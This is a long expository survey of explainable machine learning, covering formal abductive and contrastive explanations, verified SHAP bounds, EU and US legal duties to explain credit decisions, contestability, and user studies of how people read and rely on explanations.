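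Replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time to 5 seconds for the credit data and 7 for the FICO data, but the verifier could confirm only 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations. The failure rate is high even though each part has only one input, probably because the search removes as many features as it can, which leaves little margin. A small dip between two samples can then be enough to change the class.

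Most real problems involve interactions between features, but models that allow for them take longer to explain. On bike-sharing data, Refaeli and colleagues trained models whose parts could depend on up to two, three or four features. Accuracy rose from 91.6% to 91.8% and then 93.0%. The average time per explanation rose from 4 minutes to 15, and with up to four features the method finished only 32% of the cases within an hour.

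These models kept the overlap between parts small. With this restriction, Refaeli and colleagues found shorter explanations than deletion did on all nine of their datasets. When they allowed every pair of features to interact and used strong sufficiency instead, their explanations were the shortest on only four. Those average lengths are hard to compare, because each covers only the cases that the method finished. On the German credit data, deletion in a fixed order finished 4 of 200 cases.

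For one heart patient, the strong-sufficiency method returned five features (test results and observations), while deletion ordered by sensitivity returned eight. Refaeli and colleagues say that no explanation with four features exists for this patient, but their method rules out only strongly sufficient ones, so a shorter explanation with the ordinary guarantee might still exist.

Small overlaps can also arise without the designer imposing them. Refaeli and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the diabetes and heart disease data, identified the most important interactions in each, and built additive models from those alone. No group of interacting features had more than four members, and the method explained every prediction. The additive models were slightly less accurate than the networks, making four more errors among 154 diabetes cases and two more among 61 heart patients.

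### Verified bounds on SHAP scores

Verifiers can also bound SHAP scores. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, start with all the coalitions that a feature could join in one group, and use a verifier's techniques to bound the feature's contribution across the group. They then split the group according to whether a coalition contains some other feature, and bound each half separately. If a group consists of all the coalitions that contain r particular features and exclude q others, its total weight in the Shapley formula is

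r! q! / (r + q + 1)!

The score then lies between the weighted sum of the groups' lower bounds and the weighted sum of their upper bounds. A group needs no further splitting once its two bounds are equal.

The model x₁ × x₂ × x₃ again serves as an example, with every feature 1 in the instance and 0 in the baseline. Adding x₁ never changes the output when x₂ is absent, so the coalitions without x₂, which carry half the weight, have a contribution of zero and need no further splitting. Splitting the other half by x₃ gives one group with a contribution of zero and one with a contribution of 1 and a weight of 2!/3! = 1/3, so the score of x₁ is exactly 1/3. In larger models, a single bound can determine the contributions of millions of coalitions in this way.

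On German credit, a dataset small enough for full enumeration, enumeration took 9 seconds and the new method took 20. On larger datasets, enumeration ran out of memory. The new method found exact scores for a dataset with 2²⁵ coalitions (about 34 million) in just over 5 minutes. For sonar data with 2⁶⁰ coalitions, it found no exact scores within the 10-minute limit, but in 13 seconds it located each score to within 10% of the network's output in either direction. That precision is enough to identify a dominant feature but not to rank features with similar scores. For three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, the method produced no tight bounds.

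The number of coalitions is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. For an image of a handwritten 2 divided into 64 squares, the method computed exact scores for the class "4" in 34 seconds, despite the 2⁶⁴ coalitions. Boetius and colleagues attribute this speed to the network's output being constant across many coalitions. The choice of baseline probably helped, since a black baseline leaves squares that are already black unchanged. The type of network also matters. On one dataset, exact scores took 25 seconds for a ReLU network but 670 seconds for a tanh network, because tanh is a smooth curve with no linear pieces for the bounds to match.

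Exact scores let us measure the errors of the usual approximations. A single run of an approximate method is much faster than the exact calculation, but it does not show how large its error may be. On two of three datasets, repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to estimate that error took longer than calculating the exact scores. The verified bounds remove only this approximation error. An exact SHAP score can still be zero for a relevant feature, and the theorem about complete and linear scores still applies to it.

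### The distance to language models

The breast cancer model of Refaeli and colleagues illustrates the scale of these experiments. It has 30 features and a separate network for each feature and each pair of features, which makes 465 networks and about 3 million parameters with the default layers. A language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, is a thousand times larger and does not divide into separate networks that a verifier could examine one by one. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

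Text poses obstacles besides size. If the text's length is fixed, a guarantee would have to cover every choice of the words left free, each of which could be any of tens of thousands. If the length may also vary, even fixing every word may not guarantee the label, as the example of "great" and "not great" showed.

### Bugs in the explainer

A proof that an algorithm returns AXps does not guarantee that a program implements it correctly. Marques-Silva notes that formal guarantees matter only if people can validate the software, and cites a 2025 study in which Huang and co-authors found bugs in PyXAI, a publicly available logic-based explainer. Users can't easily notice such bugs because incorrect AXps look just like correct ones.

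An independent solver can check an explanation with one query for sufficiency and one more for each feature it contains. If the explanation is not sufficient, the solver returns a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the model. Confirming that an explanation is sufficient is harder, because the user has to trust the solver's finding that no counterexample exists. Many SAT solvers can output a proof of this finding, which a much simpler program can check.

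Certifying an explainer means proving that the program is correct for every input it accepts. Hurault and Marques-Silva published work on a certified explainer for monotonic classifiers in 2023. These classifiers are a relatively easy case because testing sufficiency only requires running the model on an extreme input, without a solver. A certified explainer for neural networks would also have to account for the verifier and its arithmetic. Bassan and colleagues note that verifiers often work with numerical tolerances, so a rounding error could matter when the network's output is very close to the boundary between two classes.

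## Interviews, surveys and law: what people ask of an explanation

A certified explainer would return exactly what its definition describes. But to find out whether people want such explanations, researchers need evidence from psychology, the law, and interviews with people who build or use models.

### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and finds that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective, causal and fitted to the listener.

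People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and Miller calls the alternative the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers only the first question. A foil also makes the answer shorter. If a program labels a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs, even though this wouldn't distinguish a beetle from a fly.

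Contrastive explanations (CXps) fit this pattern, but their definition accepts a change to any other class, while the person asking usually has a specific class in mind. For example, a lender offers a small loan to an applicant with a guarantor but no permanent job, and refuses anyone with neither. The set {guarantor} is a CXp for the small loan, because without the guarantor the lender would refuse. But it doesn't explain why the applicant didn't get a large loan. Replacing the condition κ(x) ≠ c with κ(x) = c′, where c′ is the outcome the person expected, solves this problem.

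Some questions compare two people or two times, such as "Why did the bank refuse me and approve my neighbour?" or "Why did it refuse me this year and not last year?" Attributions suit these questions if the neighbour or last year's application is the baseline. The average applicant is a common baseline, but it may not be the comparison the person had in mind.

Selection means picking one or two causes out of many. People explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 by its faulty seals rather than the oxygen in the air, although both were necessary, because only the seals were abnormal. An abductive explanation (AXp) cannot make this distinction, because it must contain both conditions if the model predicts an explosion only when both hold. An attribution with an ordinary launch as its baseline gives oxygen a score of zero, since every launch has it. But people also tend to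 prefer necessary causes, which are easy to identify in logic because they are the features that occur in every AXp. For Greg, whom the college admitted, that feature is the entrance exam.

Miller reports that statistics alone make unsatisfying explanations. A student who asks why they got 50% on an exam learns little from hearing that most students did. A probabilistic AXp such as "three quarters of applicants with a permanent job get approved" has the same weakness. The other formal definitions are causal only in a narrow sense, because they describe how inputs affect the model's output but not how inputs affect each other. For example, they leave out that a higher income tends to increase savings.

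Finally, a good explainer considers what the listener already believes and answers follow-up questions. The formal definitions do not include a listener, so an explainer that takes only a model and an instance must give Alice, her loan officer and a regulator the same answer.

Miller's evidence is mostly about people explaining everyday events to other people, so it supports only tentative conclusions about models. Philosophers also disagree about whether every explanation has a foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and Miller mentions the view that questions asked out of curiosity may have no foil.

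### The questions that designers hear

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020; Sarah Miller, not the author of the survey) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what users of their AI products wanted to know. The interviewers first asked what questions users had, then showed cards with questions that existing explanation methods can answer. They collected 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the categories on the cards. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what experience other people have had with it.

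Questions about why the system gave a particular output came up for every product and often ranked at the top. They usually followed a surprise, which agrees with Miller's account of foils. One designer complained that LIME might attribute a forecast of poor sales for a pair of trousers to their boot cut, but could not show whether a skinny cut would sell better.

The explanation people needed also depended on what they planned to do next. A supply-chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late wants to know whether the cause is the weather, which nobody can change, or a problem that a phone call would fix, and a feature score does not show which.

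Questions about what would happen under other circumstances ranked low, and users had asked only three of them. This is weak evidence against counterfactual explanations, because few commercial products offered them at the time and people may not ask for something they have never seen. The designers thought such explanations could be useful. The study's main limitation is that it relied on designers from one company to report what users had asked.

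### Developers, decision-makers, auditors and the people affected

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the others described how their organisations used them. Most explanations went to the engineers who built the models. These engineers wanted to find out why a model did badly on some inputs or which features they could drop. Feature scores were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common scores.

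Some decision-makers, including loan officers and content moderators, also received feature scores, which the organisations judged by completeness. But a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model needs to know whether it is wrong about this applicant. Many organisations also treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation. This makes it hard to recognise a correct explanation of a bad model, the problem that led Sundararajan and colleagues to use axioms.

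Auditors are concerned with the model as a whole. In the financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues studied, internal risk and legal teams had to review every model before use, and they wanted to check whether small changes in the inputs caused unexpectedly large changes in the output and whether the model's reasoning was sound. A set of scores for one applicant cannot settle either question. Verified guarantees over a range of inputs are more useful for this, and so are global sufficient sets, which identify the features that can ever affect the class.

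The people affected by decisions rarely saw any explanation. One company that explained credit models to banks could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", but did not yet show its explanations to the banks' customers. The statement gives no baseline, and a customer might take it to mean that a slightly different age would have helped. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, an online study of 200 people by Xuan, Small and colleagues, found that readers often inferred information that feature scores do not contain.

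Newer surveys have done little to fill this gap. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey of 148 people, aimed at students and research staff. Respondents chose the best explanations of how a network recognised animals in photographs, and their choices correlated with the body parts they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk. The survey therefore shows which explanations look right to people, but not whether the network used the trunk. Participants in the 2025 and 2026 surveys and interviews described at the start were also researchers and practitioners, not refused applicants.

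### Duties to explain in the European Union

Researchers have seldom asked refused applicants what they want, but the law gives these applicants some rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. It also requires safeguards, which normally include the right to contest such a decision and to have a human intervene.

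In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet, which told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought it should list scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the information.

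The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, the Court's press release on the judgment). Merely giving the person a formula or algorithm is not concise and intelligible enough. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

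No single formal explanation clearly meets this standard. A counterfactual shows how different data would have changed the result, but may leave out some of the data used. Alice's only AXp is {income}, although the bank also uses her debt. A feature can have a SHAP score of zero even if the model uses it. To report which data a model uses, a company needs the global sufficient set as well as an explanation of the individual decision.

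Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes part. For those decisions, an explanation of κ alone would omit the human's reasons.

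*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, says that the article applies from 2 August 2026. But an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone still apply from 2 August. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains the main requirements for high-risk systems, so it has probably applied since that date. A company could still argue that the right under Article 86 depends on a classification whose full rules start later.

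### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them.

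For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons, which use different baselines. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose Alice's bank refuses an applicant with 56 points, who has an income of 38 thousand dollars and a debt of 20 thousand. Compared with the average applicant (income 40, debt 5), income scores −2 × 2 = −4 and debt −15, so both are reasons. Compared with the average applicant who only just passes (income 34, debt 8), income scores +4 × 2 = +8 and debt −12, so debt is the only reason.

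The applicant cannot learn from either list what would be enough for approval. Cheon and colleagues found in tests on credit data that a list of high-scoring features may contain none that could reverse a refusal by itself.

### Contesting a decision

Advice on how to succeed next time presupposes that the decision was correct, but someone who contests a decision thinks it may be wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. They argue that counterfactual explanations often fail to provide such information.

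One reason is that many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and the company chooses which to report. "With another internship, you would have got an interview" may be true of an applicant who would also have got an interview if he had been white. Tools that give advice leave out race because nobody can change it, but a discrimination claim depends on whether race made a difference. Sometimes changing only the applicant's race or only their sex would not have changed the decision, but changing both would. Huang and Grote therefore warn that the number of counterfactuals to check grows exponentially with the number of such features.

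Under the logical definitions, weak CXps are monotone, so checking whether the protected features together form one also covers every subset of them. If they do not, no combination of changes to them alone would have altered the decision. But this test misses proxies, such as a postcode that indicates race.

Other errors involve facts the model never received. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which the body tends to have too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your predicted risk would be lower" could help him object only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

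Mistakes in the data are a simpler case. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about some other feature would not reveal the mistake, so Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm their data.

An AXp that lists the recorded values would also work here. If correcting the record would change the decision, the incorrect features form a weak CXp. Every AXp then contains at least one of these features, by hitting-set duality, so Aisha can find a mistake by checking the values listed in whichever AXp she receives. An AXp that covers only nearby inputs does not ensure this, because the correct values may be too far from the recorded ones.

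Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The limit is needed because unrestricted queries could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Case workers would make the process more expensive, which weakens the claim that counterfactuals are a cheap way to explain decisions.

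Whether a system is reliable in general is a separate question. Huang and Grote point out that developers usually answer it using the model's record on test data, without explaining any decision.

| Question | Closest formal object | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Why this? | An AXp | Which features are unusual, what the listener already knows, and any other AXps |
| Why not that? | A CXp for the outcome the person expected, or scores with another person as the baseline | For the CXp, the new values needed; for the scores, whether any one difference would have been enough |
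| What should I change? | A conjunctive counterfactual explanation | Whether the person can make the change, what it costs and how it affects other features |
| Was the decision wrong? | A check for a weak CXp among protected features, or an AXp with the recorded values | Proxies, facts the model never received, and whether the rule itself is fair |
| Can I rely on this system? | A verified guarantee over a range of inputs | How often the predictions are true, and whether they will stay true as conditions change |

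## Experiments with people who receive the explanations

Whether an explanation helps the person who gets it is a matter for experiment, and the answer can depend on what the experimenter measures. Suppose a bank starts giving its loan officers SHAP scores for each application. The officers may then:

- understand the model better, so that they can predict how it would treat another applicant;
- feel more satisfied with the model, or say that they trust it more;
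- make more accurate decisions about who will repay;
- rely on the model more appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in which feature-importance explanations helped people predict a model's outputs but made them worse at detecting its mistakes.

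Some experiments test a formal definition directly, by showing participants scores or rules that satisfy it or by asking them to judge the underlying axioms. Others test only a property that is desirable under the definitions, such as brevity.

### Do people share credit as Shapley values do?

Lundberg and Lee asked people recruited online to divide the credit for an output, then compared the most common answer with the scores from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT. In one task, 30 people explained a patient's sickness score of 2. The score was 5 for patients with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for patients with both, and 0 for patients with neither. In the other task, 52 people read about three men who won a dollar for each question that the best of them had answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they won $5. In both tasks, the most common answer was much closer to SHAP's scores than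 to those of the other methods.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a similar test with 34 people. A patient's risk of disease rose from 20 to 80 because of a fever and a cough, and participants divided the 60 points between the two symptoms. SHAP's equal split was the most common choice. A smaller group gave more to the fever, which came first in the decision tree, and a still smaller group gave more to the cough.

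The two tasks about symptoms are weak evidence for Shapley values in particular. In each task, both symptoms play the same role, so every method that is symmetric and complete gives them equal scores. Someone who ignored the model and split the total equally would also agree with SHAP. The story of the three men is more informative. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing, while an equal split between the two who scored would give $2.50 each. Integrated Gradients, which was not in the comparison, would give all $5 to the first man if the baseline is zero for everyone. But people's answers to a story about sharing winnings may also reflect their ideas of fairness, which need not match what they want to know about a loan refusal.

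*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) extended the comparison to four sickness scores with three symptoms, some with interactions between symptoms and one without. For each score, participants divided the credit for three patients. The researchers added up the absolute differences between each method's scores and the participants' consensus. This is a broader test of whether a method divides credit as people would, but it does not test whether people who receive the scores can use them.

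### SHAP scores in use

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) tested whether SHAP scores help people check cases that a model has flagged. Participants worked both with and without the scores. SHAP had no significant effect on how well they did the task (p = 0.76). The estimated odds of success were 13% higher with SHAP, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to 2.6 times the odds without it. The experiment could therefore have missed a fairly large benefit.

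A pretest for the same study found that for most cases the SHAP scores agreed strongly with people's views of which features mattered. Participants did not make better decisions on the cases where agreement was higher and, if anything, did worse. The paper treats this result as non-significant, although the confidence interval excludes zero. The pattern was similar with and without SHAP, so it may only reflect which cases were difficult.

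*RankSHAP* (2024) studied a version of Shapley values for search engines. Thirty people saw sets of five short passages with bar charts of word scores. The scores came from RankSHAP, one of three rival methods, or a random procedure. Participants tried to put the passages in the model's order and guess the search query. The random scores are a useful control because people can do part of this task by reading the passages and ignoring the charts. The paper suggests that participants may have relied on what they already thought about the topics.

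The same problem came up when *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) compared SHAP with LIME. In a trial run, participants saw feature names such as "crime rate" and read their own interpretations of these names into the explanations instead of relying on what SHAP or LIME reported. The main experiment randomly assigned 47 people to one of the two methods and measured separately how well they understood the explanations and how well they could make predictions with them.

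### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan and colleagues measured this kind of misreading in a study of 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false but gave no basis for judging the other, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

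On the first statement, 68% of participants answered correctly with a bar chart of feature importance, 85% with a picture of how the prediction changes with two features, 53% with a counterfactual, and 50% with the model itself, shown as an equation or a tree. On the second statement, counterfactuals did best, but only 39% of participants who saw them recognised that they could not infer the answer, compared with the third who would be right by picking one of the three options at random. The bar chart and the picture, which people found easiest to understand, did worse than counterfactuals.

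One of the unsupported statements about the bar chart was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall, but not the direction of its effect. Although these were not SHAP scores, the mistake resembles inferring from a score what a change in the feature would do, which Bilodeau and co-authors proved unsafe. Participants who made such mistakes with the bar chart were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

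The differences between the four explanations are less certain than the general pattern. Each explanation needed its own statements, some of which may have been harder than others. The format also varied, since the counterfactual was a sentence and the feature importance was a chart. Xuan and colleagues chose the usual format for each type to keep the study realistic, so the results mix the effects of content and presentation.

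Local scores can lead people to a similar error. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Chromik and co-authors in which people who saw additive scores for single predictions drew conclusions about the model as a whole. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) tested explanations that mark each word of a text by its importance in two experiments, one with 64 people and randomised scores and one with 36 people and SHAP values. People's reading of a word's score depended partly on the words next to it, so the axioms that determine the score don't determine how important the word will seem to a reader.

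### Explanations with a guarantee

There seem to be no published experiments in which people receive abductive explanations (AXps) or contrastive explanations (CXps) and then try to use them.

The nearest substitute is an experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues with 252 adults in the United States. Its model approves or rejects loans based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Participants saw 12 rejected applications, each with a counterfactual. Three of the six groups saw a single point, such as an income of $854. The other three saw a region, which gives a range for every feature, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. The method that computed the regions guarantees that the model approves every application inside them. An inflated explanation of an approval must meet the same condition, but its ranges must also be as large as possible.

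| Average score | Region | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the model (out of 12) | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 25) | 18.33 | 13.49 |
| Confidence in predictions (out of 4) | 2.17 | 1.31 |

Regions also increased satisfaction and, by a smaller amount, trust, and they took no longer to use. The researchers presented both types as a table, as text or as a diagram. Presentation made no significant difference to understanding, so the advantage of regions must come mainly from their content. People with diagrams finished in 6 minutes on average, compared with 8 minutes for people with text.

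However, a region contains much more information than a point, and that information helped in answering the questions. Four of the 12 asked which change would probably lead to approval, four asked whether the model would approve a new application, and four asked for which feature of an approved application a small change was most likely to lose the approval. A single point gives almost no information about where approval ends, so people who had only points could do little better than guess on the last four. Guessing on all 12 would give a score of a little over 4, if the last kind of question offered all four features as answers.

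The experiment therefore shows that lay people can understand and use ranges, which is encouraging for inflated explanations. But it does not isolate the value of the guarantee, which would require a third group given ranges of similar size that usually, but not always, lead to approval.

### Shorter explanations

Minimality is the property of AXps that most obviously concerns the reader, since it removes every feature that the guarantee does not need. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, ran six experiments on the complexity of explanations. Each began with 100 people, of whom between 70 and 88 remained after those who failed the practice questions were excluded. The explanations were lists of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Participants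 saw facts about an alien, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds (food, medicine) | Change in satisfaction on a 10-point scale (food, medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8, 3.3 | −0.17, −0.19 |
| One more newly defined concept | 8.4, 4.6 | −0.21, −0.02 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4, 2.1 | −0.18, −0.15 |
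| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3, 1.7 | −0.19, −0.03 |

Going from 2 lines to 10 thus added about half a minute and lowered satisfaction by 1.3 to 1.5 points. Adding lines was the only change with statistically clear effects on both measures in both settings. Accuracy changed much less, falling slightly as the rules got longer. In the medical setting it rose with more new concepts, perhaps because these made people slow down and concentrate. The participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, and the practice questions had removed those who found the task hardest.

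Surprisingly, defining a concept made the rules harder to use. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules repeated "checking the news or coughing" in full than when one line called this "windy" and later lines used that word.

It is unclear how far this applies to AXps. An AXp is a single rule, and AXps differ in how many conditions they contain. Narayanan and colleagues varied the recommendations instead of the conditions, because readers could scan the conditions quickly. If that is right, a few unnecessary features in an explanation may add little to the reading time.

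Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions, with one, two or three features mentioned in each explanation. Participants rated explanations with two features as understandable most often. They rated explanations with one feature as detailed enough about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three.

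This result may not count against minimality. A one-feature AXp such as Alice's {income} leaves out nothing that the guarantee needs, but the explanations in this study came from LIME, a counterfactual search or a combination of the two, and none came with a guarantee that the features it named were sufficient for the decision. People may have been right to think that one feature did not explain enough. The ratings also do not show whether the longer explanations helped people predict or decide anything.

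### Removing and grouping details

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, measured participants' performance as well as their opinions. Participants learned a rule from two explained examples, such as why a particular flower has a scent, then classified six new flowers without explanations. They repeated this with mushrooms and cacti. One group saw full explanations. Another saw explanations without details that were the same in every case, such as "spiky leaves" when all the flowers had them. A third saw explanations with grouped values, such as "water or mud" instead of "water". The fourth saw explanations with both changes.

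Grouping improved accuracy with or without removal (p = 0.009 for grouping alone and 0.016 for both changes, each compared with full explanations), but removal alone did not. According to the paper's abstract, removal led to faster answers, but only the group with both changes was significantly faster than the group with full explanations. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

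The sample was small and unevenly divided, with 15 people in the removal group and 44 in the group with both changes. The paper reports 99 participants, but its group sizes add up to 97. The overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Both changes have counterparts among the logical definitions. Grouped values work like the sets of values in an inflated explanation. Someone who reads only "water" has to guess how to classify a flower that grows in mud, so "water or mud" would be expected to improve accuracy. Removing "spiky leaves" gives something like an AXp under constraints, which can leave out that feature if every possible flower has it.

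### Abduction and counterexamples

Other experiments with logical explanations use the word "abduction" in a different sense. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studied ontologies, which are collections of logical statements about a subject. Users of an ontology often wonder why some conclusion does not follow. For example, a list of vegetarian ingredients does not entail that a pizza Margherita is vegetarian, because the ontology does not rule out other ingredients. Abduction here finds statements that would make the conclusion follow if added. A counterexample describes a situation that fits the ontology but not the conclusion, such as a Margherita with ham. Neither is an AXp, which explains a conclusion that does follow.

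In an online experiment, 63 computer science students saw abductive explanations, counterexamples or no explanation, and then judged whether similar statements followed. Their average scores were 20.8, 21.5 and 21.2 out of 24, which did not differ significantly. The tasks were probably too easy, since even the group without explanations got 88% right. The experiment also had far fewer participants than the 158 planned. Explanations could therefore still help on harder problems.

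The team then interviewed 18 regular users of an ontology editor as they repaired faulty ontologies. Sixteen preferred abductive explanations to no help, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no help. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, while six preferred the reverse. The overall preference for abduction makes sense for this task, because an abductive explanation proposes a repair and a counterexample only shows that one is needed. These preferences don't establish that either kind of explanation helped people repair ontologies better.

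A further experiment tested whether explanations should depend on what the reader already knows, as Miller's survey suggests. Ninety-five people each studied two proofs about invented subjects, one of them after a video that covered the background for about half of its steps. They could choose to open only the steps they needed. The video made no significant difference to the number of steps they opened, the time they took or how difficult they found the questions. Interviews with seven people who knew some logic suggested that some did not fully trust what they had learned from the video and opened the steps to check. A few minutes of training may also be too little to make someone an expert.

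### Trust and reliance

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) uses "abductive" in another sense, for one of three styles of reasoning that an explanation can support. The other two are inductive and deductive. In the experiments, 659 people identified handwritten digits and 665 judged whether reviews were positive or negative. They saw the AI's answer either with an explanation in one of the three styles or without an explanation. The AI was sometimes wrong, so the researchers could see whether people followed its wrong answers.

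Inductive explanations were the most persuasive in both tasks, and persuaded people even when the AI was wrong. The effects of the other two styles varied with the task and with how uncertain the AI was. Participants relied mainly on the digit or the review itself, which limited how much any explanation could change their decisions. A loan officer who cannot see whether an applicant will repay may depend more on the model and its explanation.

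More detail can have the same drawback. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study of medical decision support by Bussone and co-authors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust. A designer who measured only trust would choose the detailed version. VanNostrand and colleagues found higher trust for regions, but this may also reflect over-reliance, since they did not test whether people would notice a bad decision by the model.

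### Would a false explanation do as well?

Supporters of formal criteria can reply that experiments with people cannot replace a proof that an explanation is true of the model, because a convincing but false explanation would also succeed in many of these experiments. Narayanan and colleagues warn that it may be possible to manipulate trust independently of a model's accuracy. Xuan and colleagues cite research on "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information, and work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who built explanations that made unfair models look fair.

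The reply is strongest against experiments that measure satisfaction and trust, because participants usually have no way to check what they are told. It also applies to experiments on sharing credit, because a method scores well there by agreeing with people's expectations, and a false explanation could be designed to agree with them. The alien experiments had no model. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and participants checked only whether a recommendation matched those rules.

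A false explanation is much less likely to pass a test of whether people can predict the model's behaviour. If the regions in the loan experiment had been wrong, people who trusted them would have given wrong answers about new applications. But the test detects only errors that affect the answers to its questions. An explanation that hid the model's use of race would not make people's predictions worse if all the applicants in the test were of the same race.

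People can also misinterpret accurate explanations. Xuan and colleagues chose simple models so that every explanation would be accurate, yet most participants drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. Readers of an AXp could make a similar mistake by assuming that the model ignores the features the AXp leaves out.

One experiment could test both concerns by giving some people AXps and others equally short explanations from Anchor that a solver has shown to be insufficient. Both groups would then predict the model's decisions for new applicants, including some of the solver's counterexamples, and say which features they think the model never uses. The predictions would show whether the guarantee makes a practical difference, and the answers about unused features would show how often people mistake an irrelevant feature for an unused one.
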